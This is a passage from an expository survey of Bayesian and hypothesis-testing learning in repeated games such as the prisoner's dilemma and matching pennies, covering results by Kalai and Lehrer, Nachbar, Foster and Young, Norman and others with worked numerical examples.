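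Here, "eventually" and "accurately" mean that for any margin of error, however small, there is with probability 1 a round after which each player's forecast of all later play is within that margin of the truth. From some round on, play is also within that margin of an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than the margin by changing policy.

Learning can settle down even when the opponent is learning too. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, explains why. Once a player's prior, updating rule and decision rule are fixed, they determine what it will do after every possible history. A learner therefore has a single policy from the start, even though its actions change as it learns, and the other player must learn that policy. A player who considers only fixed action frequencies can't do so, because no such frequency describes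 a learner.

### A partner who may stop cooperating

Kalai and Lehrer illustrate the theorem with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player considers the policies g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, plus g∞. The policy g_t plays grim trigger before round t and defects from round t on, whatever the opponent has done. So g₁ always defects, and g∞ is grim trigger itself.

Each round of mutual cooperation rules out one policy, so after n such rounds the player has eliminated g₁ to g_n. Bayes' rule raises the probabilities of the remaining policies by the same factor. The probability of grim trigger is then its prior probability divided by the total prior probability of the remaining policies.

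Whether a player cooperates long enough to learn this depends on how soon it expects the other to stop. Suppose it sees a constant chance h that the other player, having cooperated so far, stops in the current round. With the payoffs used so far, the player can compare defecting now with cooperating once more and defecting in the next round. Cooperating costs 1 now, whatever the other does. It pays off only if the other player cooperates both now and in the next round, which has probability (1 − h)². The player then gets 3 in the next round instead of 1. One more round of cooperation is therefore worthwhile when

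2δ(1 − h)² ≥ 1.

Since h never changes, a player who finds one more round of cooperation worthwhile will find the next one worthwhile too, and so will cooperate for as long as the other does. At δ = 0.9, this requires h to be below about 0.25. More patience raises this limit only slightly, to about 0.29 as δ approaches 1, because the player expects cooperation to end soon anyway.

A player who believes in a constant h is certain that the other will eventually stop cooperating. Suppose instead that the player allows for lasting cooperation by assigning a prior probability of 1% to grim trigger and the remaining 99% to h = 0.2. The player's beliefs then change as follows.

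| Rounds of mutual cooperation so far | Probability of grim trigger | Chance that the other stops in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | 9% | 18% |
| 20 | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 89% | 2% |
| 40 | 99% | 0.3% |

With δ = 0.9, this player never has a reason to stop cooperating first. Two such players cooperate forever, and after forty rounds each is nearly sure that the other will keep cooperating. If h is 0.4 instead and everything else stays the same, both players defect in round 1. Only g₁ defects that early, so each becomes certain that the other always defects, and neither ever cooperates.

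Both pairs satisfy the theorem's assumptions and end in an equilibrium with accurate forecasts. They have the same learning rule, payoffs and patience, and only their priors determine whether they end up with 2 or 1 per round.

### Why the forecasts become accurate

The first of the proof's three steps is to show that the forecasts improve. If a player gives a prior probability of 0.01 to its opponent playing grim trigger, it must give at least that probability to the opponent always cooperating as long as the player does too. This probability is the product of the chances the player gives to cooperation in round 1, round 2 and so on. If it put the chance at 80% or less in 21 rounds, the product would be at most 0.8²¹, or about 0.009, which is too small. A player facing grim trigger can therefore make at most twenty forecasts that bad, however long the game lasts. The same arithmetic limits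 the number of surprises in the repeated game of chicken.

For policies that randomize, Kalai and Lehrer could rely on a theorem about "merging of opinions" that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The theorem covers forecasts of the whole future and assumes less than a grain of truth. It requires only absolute continuity, which means that the player never gave probability zero to something that can happen.

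Players can fail to learn to predict each other even when play looks stable. Two players with δ = 0.9 who both believe in a constant h = 0.2 and give grim trigger no probability will cooperate forever, yet after a thousand rounds each still sees a 20% chance that the other will stop in the next one. Their forecasts don't merge with the truth because each was certain that the other would stop at some point, and neither does. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for forecasts to merge with the truth, but these two players cooperate without it.

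Priors that satisfy the grain of truth condition are hard to find, because each player's prior affects the policy that the other's prior has to include. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs some such priors.

### From accurate forecasts to an equilibrium

Second, once the forecasts are accurate, the players are in a subjective equilibrium. Each player's policy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs match what happens in play. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if the player tried something else.

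The third step is to find a Nash equilibrium with the same play. Each player's new policy keeps its actions on the path unchanged but responds to deviations as the other player expects. Nobody deviates, so play stays the same, and each player's beliefs are now true. For example, the player who mistakes tit-for-tat for grim trigger keeps cooperating because of that mistake. If the opponent did use grim trigger, the two would play the same way, and at δ = 0.9 their policies would form a Nash equilibrium.

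The theorem guarantees only an approximate equilibrium because players' forecasts are only nearly right. Discounting keeps the resulting loss small, since errors about distant rounds carry little weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the theorem for artificial agents. Agents that satisfy the grain-of-truth condition reach an approximate subjective equilibrium, which a separate result by Kalai and Lehrer links to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

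The resulting equilibrium need not be subgame-perfect, because the third step makes any punishment a player fears part of the other player's policy, even if the threat is not credible.

### Beliefs that play never tests

Suppose a player with h = 0.4 meets one with h = 0.2, both again giving grim trigger a 1% prior. The first defects in round 1 while the second cooperates, and both defect from then on. Both now predict each other's future play perfectly, but the first player has learned only that its partner is not g₁. Its probability for grim trigger rises from 1% to about 1.7% and stays there, even though its partner is using grim trigger. At δ = 0.9, the first player gets a discounted total of 12, whereas cooperating would have earned it 20.

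This player has learned what happens after it defects, but not what would have happened if it had cooperated. It stays pessimistic about cooperation because it keeps defecting and so never tests that belief. The same mechanism supports cooperation when a player mistakes tit-for-tat for grim trigger.

Levine and Fudenberg (1993) gave a general definition of such situations in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, published the same year as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play.

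The definition allows almost any belief about situations off the path. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that it therefore leaves out how people often use what they know about others' payoffs to predict their behavior. Such knowledge could make a player doubt a threat that would hurt the person carrying it out. A stricter version from 1999 accounts for this reasoning.

Uncertainty about untested reactions can also end mutual defection. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) studied newcomers who watch a population before joining it. Everyone in the population uses the same policy, which is based on the previous round. Players occasionally make mistakes, but the newcomers don't watch long enough to learn much from them. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by 1.

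A newcomer who sees almost nothing but defection cannot tell three policies apart:

- Always defect.
- Cooperate only after both players cooperated.
- Cooperate only after the players did different things.

If it considers them equally likely and c is below 16/33 (about 0.48), its best choice is win-stay, lose-shift, the rule "cooperate if both players did the same thing last time". Much of this rule's advantage comes from exploiting the third policy, which starts cooperating after one cooperative move. Win-stay, lose-shift then defects against it until one of the players makes a mistake. But if the whole population switches to win-stay, lose-shift for this reason, its members end up cooperating with each other.

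For this cooperation to last, newcomers who see almost nothing but cooperation must choose the same rule. Kim and colleagues found that they do if c is below 2/9, again assuming that they assign equal probabilities to the policies that fit what they have seen. At higher values of c, newcomers prefer to gamble that the others will tolerate exploitation. The payoffs in the earlier examples correspond to c = 1/2, which is too high for either condition. The escape from defection also depends on the prior, because a newcomer who was confident that everyone always defects would defect too.

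### Players who sample a hypothesis or look one round ahead

Kalai and Lehrer's players weigh all their hypotheses at once. Kang argues that language models behave more like samplers, which draw one hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability and respond as if it were true. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Kang shows that sampling lowers a player's expected payoff by at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If the posterior is split 90% to 10%, for example, the expected loss is at most 0.18.

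The loss disappears as the posterior concentrates on the truth, or on hypotheses with the same best response. Kang proves that samplers then also approach a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that each player's finite list of hypotheses contains the other's actual policy, and that play eventually rules out all hypotheses except that policy and any equivalent to it. This is a strong assumption when the other player is also a sampler, because its policy is more complicated than the simple rules one might put on such a list.

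Sampling can also do permanent damage before the posterior concentrates. The earlier player with h = 0.2 and a 1% prior on grim trigger would cooperate in round 1 if it maximized its expected payoff. A sampler with the same beliefs defects in round 1 if it draws g₁ or g₂, because the best response to a partner who is about to stop cooperating is to stop first. This happens with a probability of about 36%, and a partner using grim trigger then never cooperates again.

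Kang proves that players who predict each other's next action and choose the best immediate reply converge to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, so looking only one round ahead rules out cooperation, however accurate the predictions are.

### Bayesian players who copy instead of maximizing

A player can also infer how cooperative its opponent is and then behave the same way. Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023) simulated Bayesian players that do this in *Inferring to C or not to C*. The opponent cooperates with probability p if the other player cooperated in the last round, and with probability q if the other player defected. The Bayesian player starts by treating 121 combinations of p and q as equally likely, updates its beliefs after every round, and adopts the most probable combination as its own. The researchers call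 this strategy Bayesian tit-for-tat.

A payoff maximizer would use the same information differently. Let r be the benefit of receiving cooperation divided by the cost of giving it. Cooperating lowers the current payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's chance of cooperating next round by p − q, so a maximizer would cooperate only if δr(p − q) ≥ 1. It would therefore exploit an opponent who always cooperates, whereas Bayesian tit-for-tat learns to cooperate with that opponent.

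Patra and colleagues tested the rule against 2,601 opponents spread evenly over the possible values of p and q. Each match lasted 700 rounds, and they averaged the payoffs over 10,000 repetitions. They used these payoffs to work out which populations could resist a small number of newcomers using a different rule.

With r = 2 (the ratio in the earlier examples) and δ = 0.75, a population using Bayesian tit-for-tat could keep out opponents with p + q above 1 and q above about 0.25. Less cooperative populations, with p + q below 1 and p below about 0.75, could keep out Bayesian tit-for-tat. The researchers explain the dividing line by noting that an initially ignorant player behaves, on average, roughly like one who flips a coin.

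When two Bayesian tit-for-tat players meet, each opens with cooperation half the time. In the researchers' approximation, they then cooperate throughout if both cooperated, defect throughout if both defected, and otherwise choose each move as if by coin flip. Their average payoff is half that of steady cooperation. For δ close to 1 and r above about 2, the same approximation implies that neither Bayesian tit-for-tat nor constant defection can invade a population using the other. Copying can therefore protect existing cooperation, but a few copiers cannot take over a large population of defectors.

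Two variants change how the player uses its estimate. The first cooperates somewhat less than its opponent, which lets it resist more kinds of opponent at r = 2, but it loses much of this advantage at r = 10. The second is more generous and is easy to exploit when r and δ are low. It does better when cooperation is valuable, the future matters and the opponent rewards cooperation without tolerating defection.

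Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, added an environment the players can damage. Mutual cooperation has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10 in a rich state and 2 in a poor one, and any defection in the rich state leads to the poor state. They compared three rules for returning to the rich state: both players must cooperate, at least one must cooperate, or no cooperation is needed. They started with 100 players who always defected and introduced new policies one at a time, with δ = 0.9.

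Under all three rules, cooperation was higher and the rich state was more common when Bayesian tit-for-tat was among the possible newcomers. The gain was largest when the rich state returned automatically. It was small when one cooperator was enough to restore the rich state, unless Bayesian newcomers appeared much more often than any other kind.

The choice of competitors made this result easier to obtain. The researchers left out every policy that used tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation in the rich state. All eight remaining fixed policies respond to cooperation there by defecting, so only the Bayesian players could sustain it. In a separate comparison with all sixteen deterministic fixed policies, Bayesian tit-for-tat outcompeted eight to ten of them, depending on the rule for getting back. Unconditional cooperators could invade Bayesian tit-for-tat because Bayesian players sometimes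 defect against each other. Defectors could then invade the unconditional cooperators.

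## Limits on what priors can achieve (1997–2023)

Kalai and Lehrer's players learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives some probability to the policy the other actually uses. Nachbar (1996) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (final version 1997) that, in many games, players can't meet this condition by considering as many policies as possible. The more policies a player considers, the more complicated its own best response becomes, and the other player's prior then has to include that response too.

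### No prior covers every opponent

No prior lets a player learn to predict every opponent. If opponents can go left or right in each round, then for any forecasting method there is an opponent that goes left whenever the method gives left a probability of at most 1/2, and right otherwise. The method's forecast of that opponent is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

Nachbar illustrates the problem with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probabilities in every round. Suppose each player believes the other follows one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss in every round. A player facing any of these would soon learn to predict it.

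None of the three is a best response to this prior, though, because none uses what the player learns. One best response for the row player is to show either side in the first round and then show the column player's first choice in every later round. The column player can likewise show the opposite of the row player's first choice in every later round.

If both players open with heads, the row player keeps showing heads and the column player switches to tails, so the row player loses every later round. Once the row player has seen both heads and tails, the fair coin is its only remaining hypothesis. All actions are equally good against a fair coin, so it still expects to win half the time and has no reason to change, even after a hundred losses in a row.

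Adding the copying policies to both priors would not solve the problem, because a best response would then also have to detect copying, which would again make it more complicated than any policy in the priors.

### Three conditions that cannot all hold

Nachbar (2003) stated the general result most clearly in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, the basis of a 2005 article. The result concerns the set of policies that each player considers possible for the other and combines three conditions.

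- **Learnability:** if both players use policies from these sets, each player's forecasts of the other's next action become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
- **Diversity:** if one player might use a policy, the other might use the same policy with the actions relabelled, for example showing tails wherever the original shows heads. For every randomized policy, the set also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomized policy would take with at least some minimum probability.
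- **Consistency:** each player has a best response, or something arbitrarily close to one, among the policies that the other considers possible.

Diversity is a weak requirement. A set containing only "always heads" and "always tails" meets it, and so does any set defined by a standard limit on complexity, such as all policies with a one-round memory. Yet Nachbar proved that in a large class of games no beliefs satisfy all three conditions. If the sets are learnable and diverse, each player's best response is a policy the other player had ruled out.

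The proof builds a do-the-opposite policy from the player's own plan. For any deterministic policy s that the row player might use, a column player who knew s could work out its next action from the shared history and choose whatever hurts the row player most. Nachbar calls the column player's policy the "evil twin" of s. In matching pennies, it always shows the opposite side of the coin from s.

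Diversity means that the twin is among the row player's hypotheses. Learnability then implies that a row player using s against the twin would learn to predict the twin's actions. It would then expect to lose every round, although it could break even by tossing a coin. Continuing with s can't be optimal, so s was not a best response. The same argument rules out every deterministic policy in the set. Randomizing doesn't help, because a randomized policy is a best response only if the deterministic policies it mixes are best responses.

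Nachbar concludes that players cannot avoid some naivety about each other. In a game where each player wants to choose a different action from the other, the evil twin of a strategy s (an opponent's strategy to which s is not a best response) is s itself. A player who could learn to predict an opponent just like itself would therefore have no best response. So players cannot always hold the seemingly reasonable belief that whatever is optimal for them is also possible for their opponent.

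Computing power doesn't remove the conflict. In the games the theorem applies to, if a player's prior includes every policy that a computer program can carry out, no program can carry out that player's best response.

Failing to predict an opponent's play is not always harmful. In fictitious play, each player assumes the other chooses actions with fixed but unknown probabilities, and chooses the best response to the frequencies seen so far. In matching pennies, both players come to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin. Neither is, but the long-run frequencies of their actions still match the equilibrium. In some games with three actions, however, play follows a cycle that an outside observer would easily spot but the players never notice.

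### Where the prisoner's dilemma stands

Nachbar's theorem holds at every discount factor if neither player has an action that guarantees them their minimax payoff. In matching pennies, for example, each player's minimax payoff is 0, but either action can lose 1. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also meet this condition.

If the players are impatient enough, the theorem requires only that neither has a dominant action, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. Only this version covers Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, because swerving guarantees the minimax payoff of 1. For those payoffs, Nachbar's proof works when δ is below 1/4.

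The prisoner's dilemma meets neither requirement, because defection is dominant and guarantees the minimax payoff of 1. All three conditions can hold together in this game. For example, if each player considers only "always cooperate" and "always defect", this set is diverse and learnable, and "always defect" is a best response within it at every discount factor. Both players then defect forever, and each predicts the other correctly.

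Being exempt from the theorem therefore does not help players cooperate. Once players hold reactive hypotheses, their best responses can still fall outside each other's priors. For example, the earlier players who were unsure whether they faced tit-for-tat or constant defection opened with a defection as a test, and neither player's prior included that policy. When grim trigger replaced tit-for-tat, the prior did include the best response. Neither kind of prior is diverse in Nachbar's sense, since both leave out the relabelled policies. The theorem leaves open whether a diverse prior can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

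### Learning only what optimizing players would do

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learnability condition is too strong. Nachbar's theorem covers the earlier coordination game, in which both players prefer matching on A to matching on B, at every discount factor. The evil twin of "always A" in this game is "always B", which gives both players 0 forever and so hurts the player using it as much as the opponent.

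Two players who both optimize and have both learned to predict each other would never play this way. Norman therefore requires players to learn only the path of play that their own optimal policies generate. Under this weaker condition, a conflict arises only if the harmful opponent is also acting in its own interest. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius". Matching pennies always has an evil genius because one player's loss is the other's gain, and Norman proves that the conflict remains in that game if the players are impatient. The theorem no longer covers coordination games.

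Norman also proves that the weaker condition, together with consistency, ensures that play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. In one example, each player in a coordination game knows that the other's policy depends on at most a certain number of past rounds, and treats all such policies as equally likely. If the limit is high enough, the set contains nearly optimal policies that eventually randomize until the two actions happen to match, and then keep matching. The players must know the limit itself, because if they knew only that some limit existed, the opponent could always do something new later.

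Under this reply, players can still learn, but they can't necessarily learn to predict everything they consider possible. The reply also leaves open which equilibrium they will reach. In the example, they may settle on B and get 1 each instead of 2. Norman's other example does lead to the efficient outcome, using a result that Alvaro Sandroni published in 2000. There each player starts out believing that the other reciprocates strictly, which makes constant cooperation optimal. Much of the cooperation thus comes from the prior, as it did from the belief in tit-for-tat in the 1982 reputation model.

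### When nobody knows the other's payoffs

Norman's repair doesn't extend to matching pennies, where the difficulty goes beyond the choice of prior. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young proved an impossibility result without restricting the players' priors or learning rules. They assumed instead that neither player knows exactly what the other wants.

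In their example, two people who each know only their own tastes play matching pennies once a day for treats. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads.

Suppose first that both players care only about today. If A expects B to show tails, A shows tails for certain. But if B predicts well, B expects this and shows heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them is randomizing, and a rational player randomizes only when two actions are exactly equally good. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, for example, B will randomize only if B's payoffs from the four possible outcomes make heads and tails equally good at exactly that probability. Only finitely many histories could have led to today's forecast, while payoffs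 can vary continuously, so the probability of an exact tie is zero, and at least one player predicts badly in every round.

The theorem extends this to players with any discount factors below 1. It assumes the following.

- The underlying game is zero-sum, and every equilibrium gives each action some probability.
- Before play begins, small random amounts shift each player's payoffs once and for all. Everyone knows how these amounts are distributed, but each player sees only its own.
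- Players optimize exactly after every history, and base their forecasts only on the actions they have seen.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning the average squared error of its forecasts does not go to zero. Play also fails to approach any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof for patient players relies on the game being almost zero-sum. If both predict well, neither can expect to gain much at the other's expense, which requires both to randomize for many rounds in a row. They would then have to be exactly indifferent each time, which again has probability zero.

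This result holds even for players who correctly weigh every type of opponent they might face, because beliefs that are right on average across those types can still be wrong about the actual opponent.

Exact optimization is the assumption that matters most. A player who accepts almost the best payoff can randomize whenever two actions are nearly equally good, and the hypothesis-testing models in the next section rely on this. The theorem also has little bearing on the prisoner's dilemma, because defection remains dominant after small changes to the payoffs. By a corollary, every finite game has some chance of failure if the random amounts are normally distributed, but only because large draws can turn it into a game like matching pennies.

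### Partners who adapt

Norman's results for coordination games, which seem safer because both players want to be predictable, assume that the partner optimizes as well. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, asked what a learner can achieve without that assumption. In their model, Alice knows the payoffs of a repeated game but not the policy of her partner, Bob. They compare her long-run average payoff with what she would have earned by following, from the start, the best of several fixed plans, such as always choosing the same action.

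Alice cannot meet this standard if Bob is unforgiving. Suppose one possible Bob gives her 2 per round as long as she has only ever chosen her first action, and another does so as long as she has only ever chosen her second. After a mistake, either one holds her to at most 1 per round forever. Her opening move is a mistake against one of them, so the best she can do is choose it at random and expect 1.5 per round.

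Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider two kinds of forgiving partner. With a **flexible** partner, Alice can judge any of her plans by trying it for a fixed number of rounds, whatever has happened before. Existing algorithms learn to do as well as the best plan against such partners by testing each plan for longer and longer. One of them still works if the number of rounds needed to judge a plan grows during the game, provided it grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played.

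Many ordinary learners are not flexible. If Bob uses fictitious play and Alice has chosen one action a thousand times, she may have to choose another more than a thousand times before he follows. A weaker condition allows for this delay. Bob is **open-ended** if each plan always leads to the same long-run average once Alice commits to it for good, however long that takes. Fictitious play is open-ended whenever the players have the same payoffs.

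This weaker kind of forgiveness is not enough. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions, and Alice gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that for every learning algorithm there is an open-ended Bob against whom Alice's average falls short of the best plan's by at least about ½((N − 2)/N)². The bound is 0.32 with ten actions and approaches 0.5 as N grows, but it is zero with two actions.

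The proof constructs Bob's strategy from Alice's algorithm. If she eventually settles on one action, Bob chooses at random until she has almost certainly settled, then matches only the action she was least likely to settle on. If she never stops switching, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current action and chooses at random for that long. He would match her after that, but she nearly always switches first. If her algorithm might do either, the proof gives Bob whichever strategy is worse for her.

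Like an evil twin, this Bob needs to know how Alice learns, and he uses that knowledge to spoil a task that he supposedly wants to succeed. The theorem therefore shows that willingness to forgive is too weak an assumption about a partner, but it doesn't show that sensible partners will fail. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that Bob adapts only when he expects to do better than with a simpler policy, or that his behavior is a best response to some limited form of reasoning about Alice. They leave finding algorithms that succeed under these assumptions to future work. It is also unclear whether the result holds if both players must be computer programs, because there may be no program that can play Bob's strategy against algorithms that sometimes settle and sometimes don't.

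### Cooperation from a wrong model

A player's model of its partner can also be wrong in a way that supports cooperation, even in the prisoner's dilemma. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (Jehiel and Samuelson, 2023) studies a version in which each player gets only a private signal of what the other did, and the signal is sometimes wrong.

Grim trigger fails in this setting, even if the signals are very accurate. Suppose both players are supposed to cooperate in the first round and one receives a signal that the other defected. That player is sure the other cooperated, so it assumes the signal is wrong and keeps cooperating. A first-round defection would therefore go unpunished, which tempts each player to defect.

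Jehiel and Samuelson's players form beliefs about each other's policies from a record of games that other people played, rather than starting with correct beliefs. The record lists the actions but not the private signals. There are too many possible histories to estimate behavior after each one, so the players sort them into "clean" histories, in which nobody has defected yet, and "dirty" ones, and work out how often people cooperated after each kind. In a small illustration with two recorded games, people cooperated in 5 of 8 choices after clean histories and 1 of 4 after dirty ones. A player assumes that its partner will cooperate at these rates, although the partner can't tell whether the history is clean.

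This mistake is most striking when the signals carry no information, because nothing a player does can then affect its partner. Suppose everyone cooperates for a certain number of rounds and then defects forever. In the record, defection always follows defection, so players conclude that defecting would cause their partner to defect. They cooperate until they think it likely enough that their partner has already stopped cooperating.

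Suppose that δ = 0.9, the payoffs are the ones used so far, and 1% of the games on record lasted a single round and ended in mutual defection. Jehiel and Samuelson's formulas then give one equilibrium in which both players cooperate for 11 rounds and another in which they cooperate for 581. The game lasts only ten rounds on average, so in practice the players in the second equilibrium cooperate until it ends.

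More accurate signals give players better reason to fear punishment. Jehiel and Samuelson show that for any δ above 1/2, the same threshold as when actions are visible, there are equilibria whose payoffs approach those of steady cooperation as the signals become perfect. The short games must be rare, but the record must contain some, so that players remember that a partner may really defect and don't take every bad signal for an error.

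These players' expectations match the averages in the record, but the players misunderstand what causes those averages. When signals carry no information, a player who realized this would defect at once and earn more. Cooperation also depends on the record. If everyone in it defected, players expect defection whatever they do, and constant defection is an equilibrium however they sort the histories.

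## Testing and replacing hypotheses (2003–2022)

Bayesian players cannot learn a policy to which their priors give no probability. Foster and Young (2003), in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, replaced the prior with a search through hypotheses. Each player holds one hypothesis about the other's policy, tests it against the other's recent actions, and draws a new one at random if it fails. The players also optimize only approximately, so Foster and Young's 2001 impossibility result does not apply.

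### One hypothesis at a time

In this model, policies and hypotheses depend only on the last m rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma with m = 1, a hypothesis consists of four numbers, each giving the other player's chance of cooperating after one possible outcome of the last round. With m = 3, it consists of 64 numbers. Each player follows these steps.

1. Play a nearly best response to the current hypothesis, giving every action at least a small probability.
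2. In each round, start a test with probability 1/s, where s is the sample size, for example 1,000 rounds.
3. Record the other player's actions for s rounds, without changing policy.
4. Keep the hypothesis if the record matches its predictions to within a set tolerance.
5. Otherwise, draw a new hypothesis at random and return to step 1. The draw may favor some hypotheses, but it must give every region of the space some chance.

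Foster and Young proved that this procedure works in any infinitely repeated finite game. If the noise is low enough, the tolerance strict enough and the samples large enough, the players' policies form an approximate equilibrium almost all of the time. The policies are also close to subgame-perfect for long stretches. The players' initial beliefs don't need to contain a grain of truth, and the players don't need to know anything about each other's payoffs.

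Unlike Kalai and Lehrer's players, these players never settle permanently, because even a correct hypothesis occasionally fails a test by chance and the search starts again. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) describes a simpler, related method and identifies two features that both methods share. Random search eventually finds an equilibrium, and inertia keeps the players there because they change nothing without evidence. They don't know they have reached an equilibrium, since neither can see whether the other could do better.

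### Why the players need noise

Accidental actions let players test beliefs about situations that would otherwise never arise. A player who mistakes a tit-for-tat opponent for a grim-trigger one will eventually defect by accident, and later cooperate by accident. The opponent will respond by defecting and then cooperating again, whereas a grim-trigger player would keep defecting. Over time, the players test each other's reactions to every short history, so they end up close to subgame-perfect equilibria and not just Nash equilibria.

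This requires large samples. Suppose each player takes the unintended action in 1% of rounds and their policies otherwise lead quickly back to cooperation. A sample of 1,000 rounds then contains about ten that follow an accidental defection by the row player alone. A situation that arises only when both players err at once occurs in about one such sample in ten.

Approximate optimization also lets players randomize when two actions are nearly equally good, as they must in matching pennies. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, defends the choice to relax exact optimization, arguing that there is little evidence people optimize exactly and that they can hardly know each other's payoffs precisely.

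The random draw of new hypotheses matters too. Young cites a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showing that when players don't know each other's payoffs and react only to the last s rounds, no rule is guaranteed to bring play to an approximate equilibrium in every game. The theorem doesn't apply to hypothesis testers, because their behavior also depends on which hypothesis they happened to draw. This randomness keeps them from getting stuck in a cycle of reacting to each other.

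### Equilibria that survive mistakes

Foster and Young's theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will approach, and the folk theorem implies that there are a great many. In *Learning to Forgive*, Norman observed that this depends on how easily the players enter and leave each one. The noise that makes the method work also distinguishes between policies that recover from mistakes and those that don't. The following figures assume the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a 1% chance that each player makes a mistake in each round.

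| Policy that both players use | Long-run average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Cooperate only if both cooperated last round (one-round grim trigger) | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.50 |
| Cooperate if both did the same thing last round (win-stay, lose-shift) | 1.97 |

With one-round grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation, which resumes only if both players make a mistake in the same round. The players therefore intend to cooperate in only 0.5% of rounds. With win-stay, lose-shift, cooperation resumes after one round of mutual defection.

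Norman calls a state of the learning process forgiving if mistakes cannot lead the players to a point where some other equilibrium would be clearly better for both. Win-stay, lose-shift is forgiving, but grim trigger is not.

The main additional assumption is conservatism, meaning that a new hypothesis nearly always lies close to the rejected one. Foster and Young had used it for a different purpose, to show that players behave almost optimally even if they foresee their own changes of mind. Norman also lets players choose any nearly best response to a new hypothesis, whereas Foster and Young tied each hypothesis to one response.

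Under these assumptions, Norman proved that two patient, conservative players spend almost all their time in nearly forgiving states if their memories are long enough, their samples are large and their mistakes are rare. A second version of the theorem requires nearly optimal behavior after every history, and probably more patience. In that version, the players are almost always close to a forgiving subgame-perfect equilibrium.

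In the prisoner's dilemma, this means payoffs close to the efficient frontier. Such payoffs don't guarantee equal cooperation, because the frontier also includes outcomes such as the lopsided cycle described earlier.

### Two players with nothing left to lose

Norman's example begins with two players who both use grim trigger. After one defects by mistake, they are locked in mutual defection, and each has a correct hypothesis about the other.

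Then one player's test wrongly rejects the correct hypothesis, and the player replaces it with a similar one. Under the new hypothesis, the other player will probably continue with grim trigger, but has a small chance of switching in a particular future round to win-stay, lose-shift (which Norman calls "perfect tit-for-tat").

The player can now plan to try win-stay, lose-shift from that round on and give up if the other player departs from it more than, say, twice. The player loses 1 point with each departure, so a failed attempt loses at most 3. At δ = 0.99, permanent defection is worth 100 points and permanent cooperation 200, so the attempt is reasonable even if it has only a small chance of success. The other player can't retaliate, because permanent defection is already the worst punishment available.

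If the other player also has a false alarm and adopts the same hypothesis around the same round, both start cooperating. Their samples then contradict the old belief in grim trigger, so further rejections are likely. Each new hypothesis gives somewhat more probability to win-stay, lose-shift, and each player tolerates more mistakes before giving up. Eventually both are almost certain that the other will keep playing win-stay, lose-shift.

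Exact optimizers would not escape in this way. A player with the same hypothesis would do slightly better by defecting in the crucial round, seeing whether the other cooperated, and cooperating later, since win-stay, lose-shift soon returns to cooperation. If both players did this, neither would see any cooperation, just as two players who each test for tit-for-tat by defecting end up defecting forever. Norman's players can escape because they sometimes choose a reply that is only nearly optimal.

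Win-stay, lose-shift requires the same tolerance for slightly suboptimal replies, because permanent defection earns slightly more against it than steady cooperation does. The total gain is 1/(1 + δ), or about half a point out of 200 at δ = 0.99, which patient players who optimize approximately can ignore.

Once the players are in a forgiving equilibrium, they have little to gain from a joint experiment, because no other equilibrium is clearly better for both. One player may come to hope that the other will tolerate exploitation, but the other has no reason to, so the attempt fails. The players leave the equilibrium only after a large, and therefore unlikely, change of hypothesis or an unlikely series of false alarms.

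False alarms do much more damage if players respond to a failed test by punishing. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, studied players who agree to randomize with certain probabilities but see only the actions chosen. They keep to the agreement until a test suggests that someone has broken it, and then punish forever. One test limits the chance of ever punishing an innocent player, but the researchers show that it deters only players who deviate in the same way every round. Another test is applied to each block of rounds separately and deters any kind of deviation, but it doesn't limit the overall chance of false punishment. If each block had a 1% chance of a false alarm, for example, cooperation would have about an even chance of surviving 69 blocks.

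### The secret handshake

The idea of experimenting when there is nothing to lose comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies populations where more successful policies spread. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, imagined a population stuck in an inefficient equilibrium and a few mutants who can send a costless signal, or "secret handshake". The mutants play the old equilibrium with anyone who doesn't signal and the better one with each other, so they do better than the rest and spread. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this produces only temporary cooperation, since a later mutant can give the signal and then defect. Robson argued that in the repeated game it seems to make cooperation inevitable in the end.

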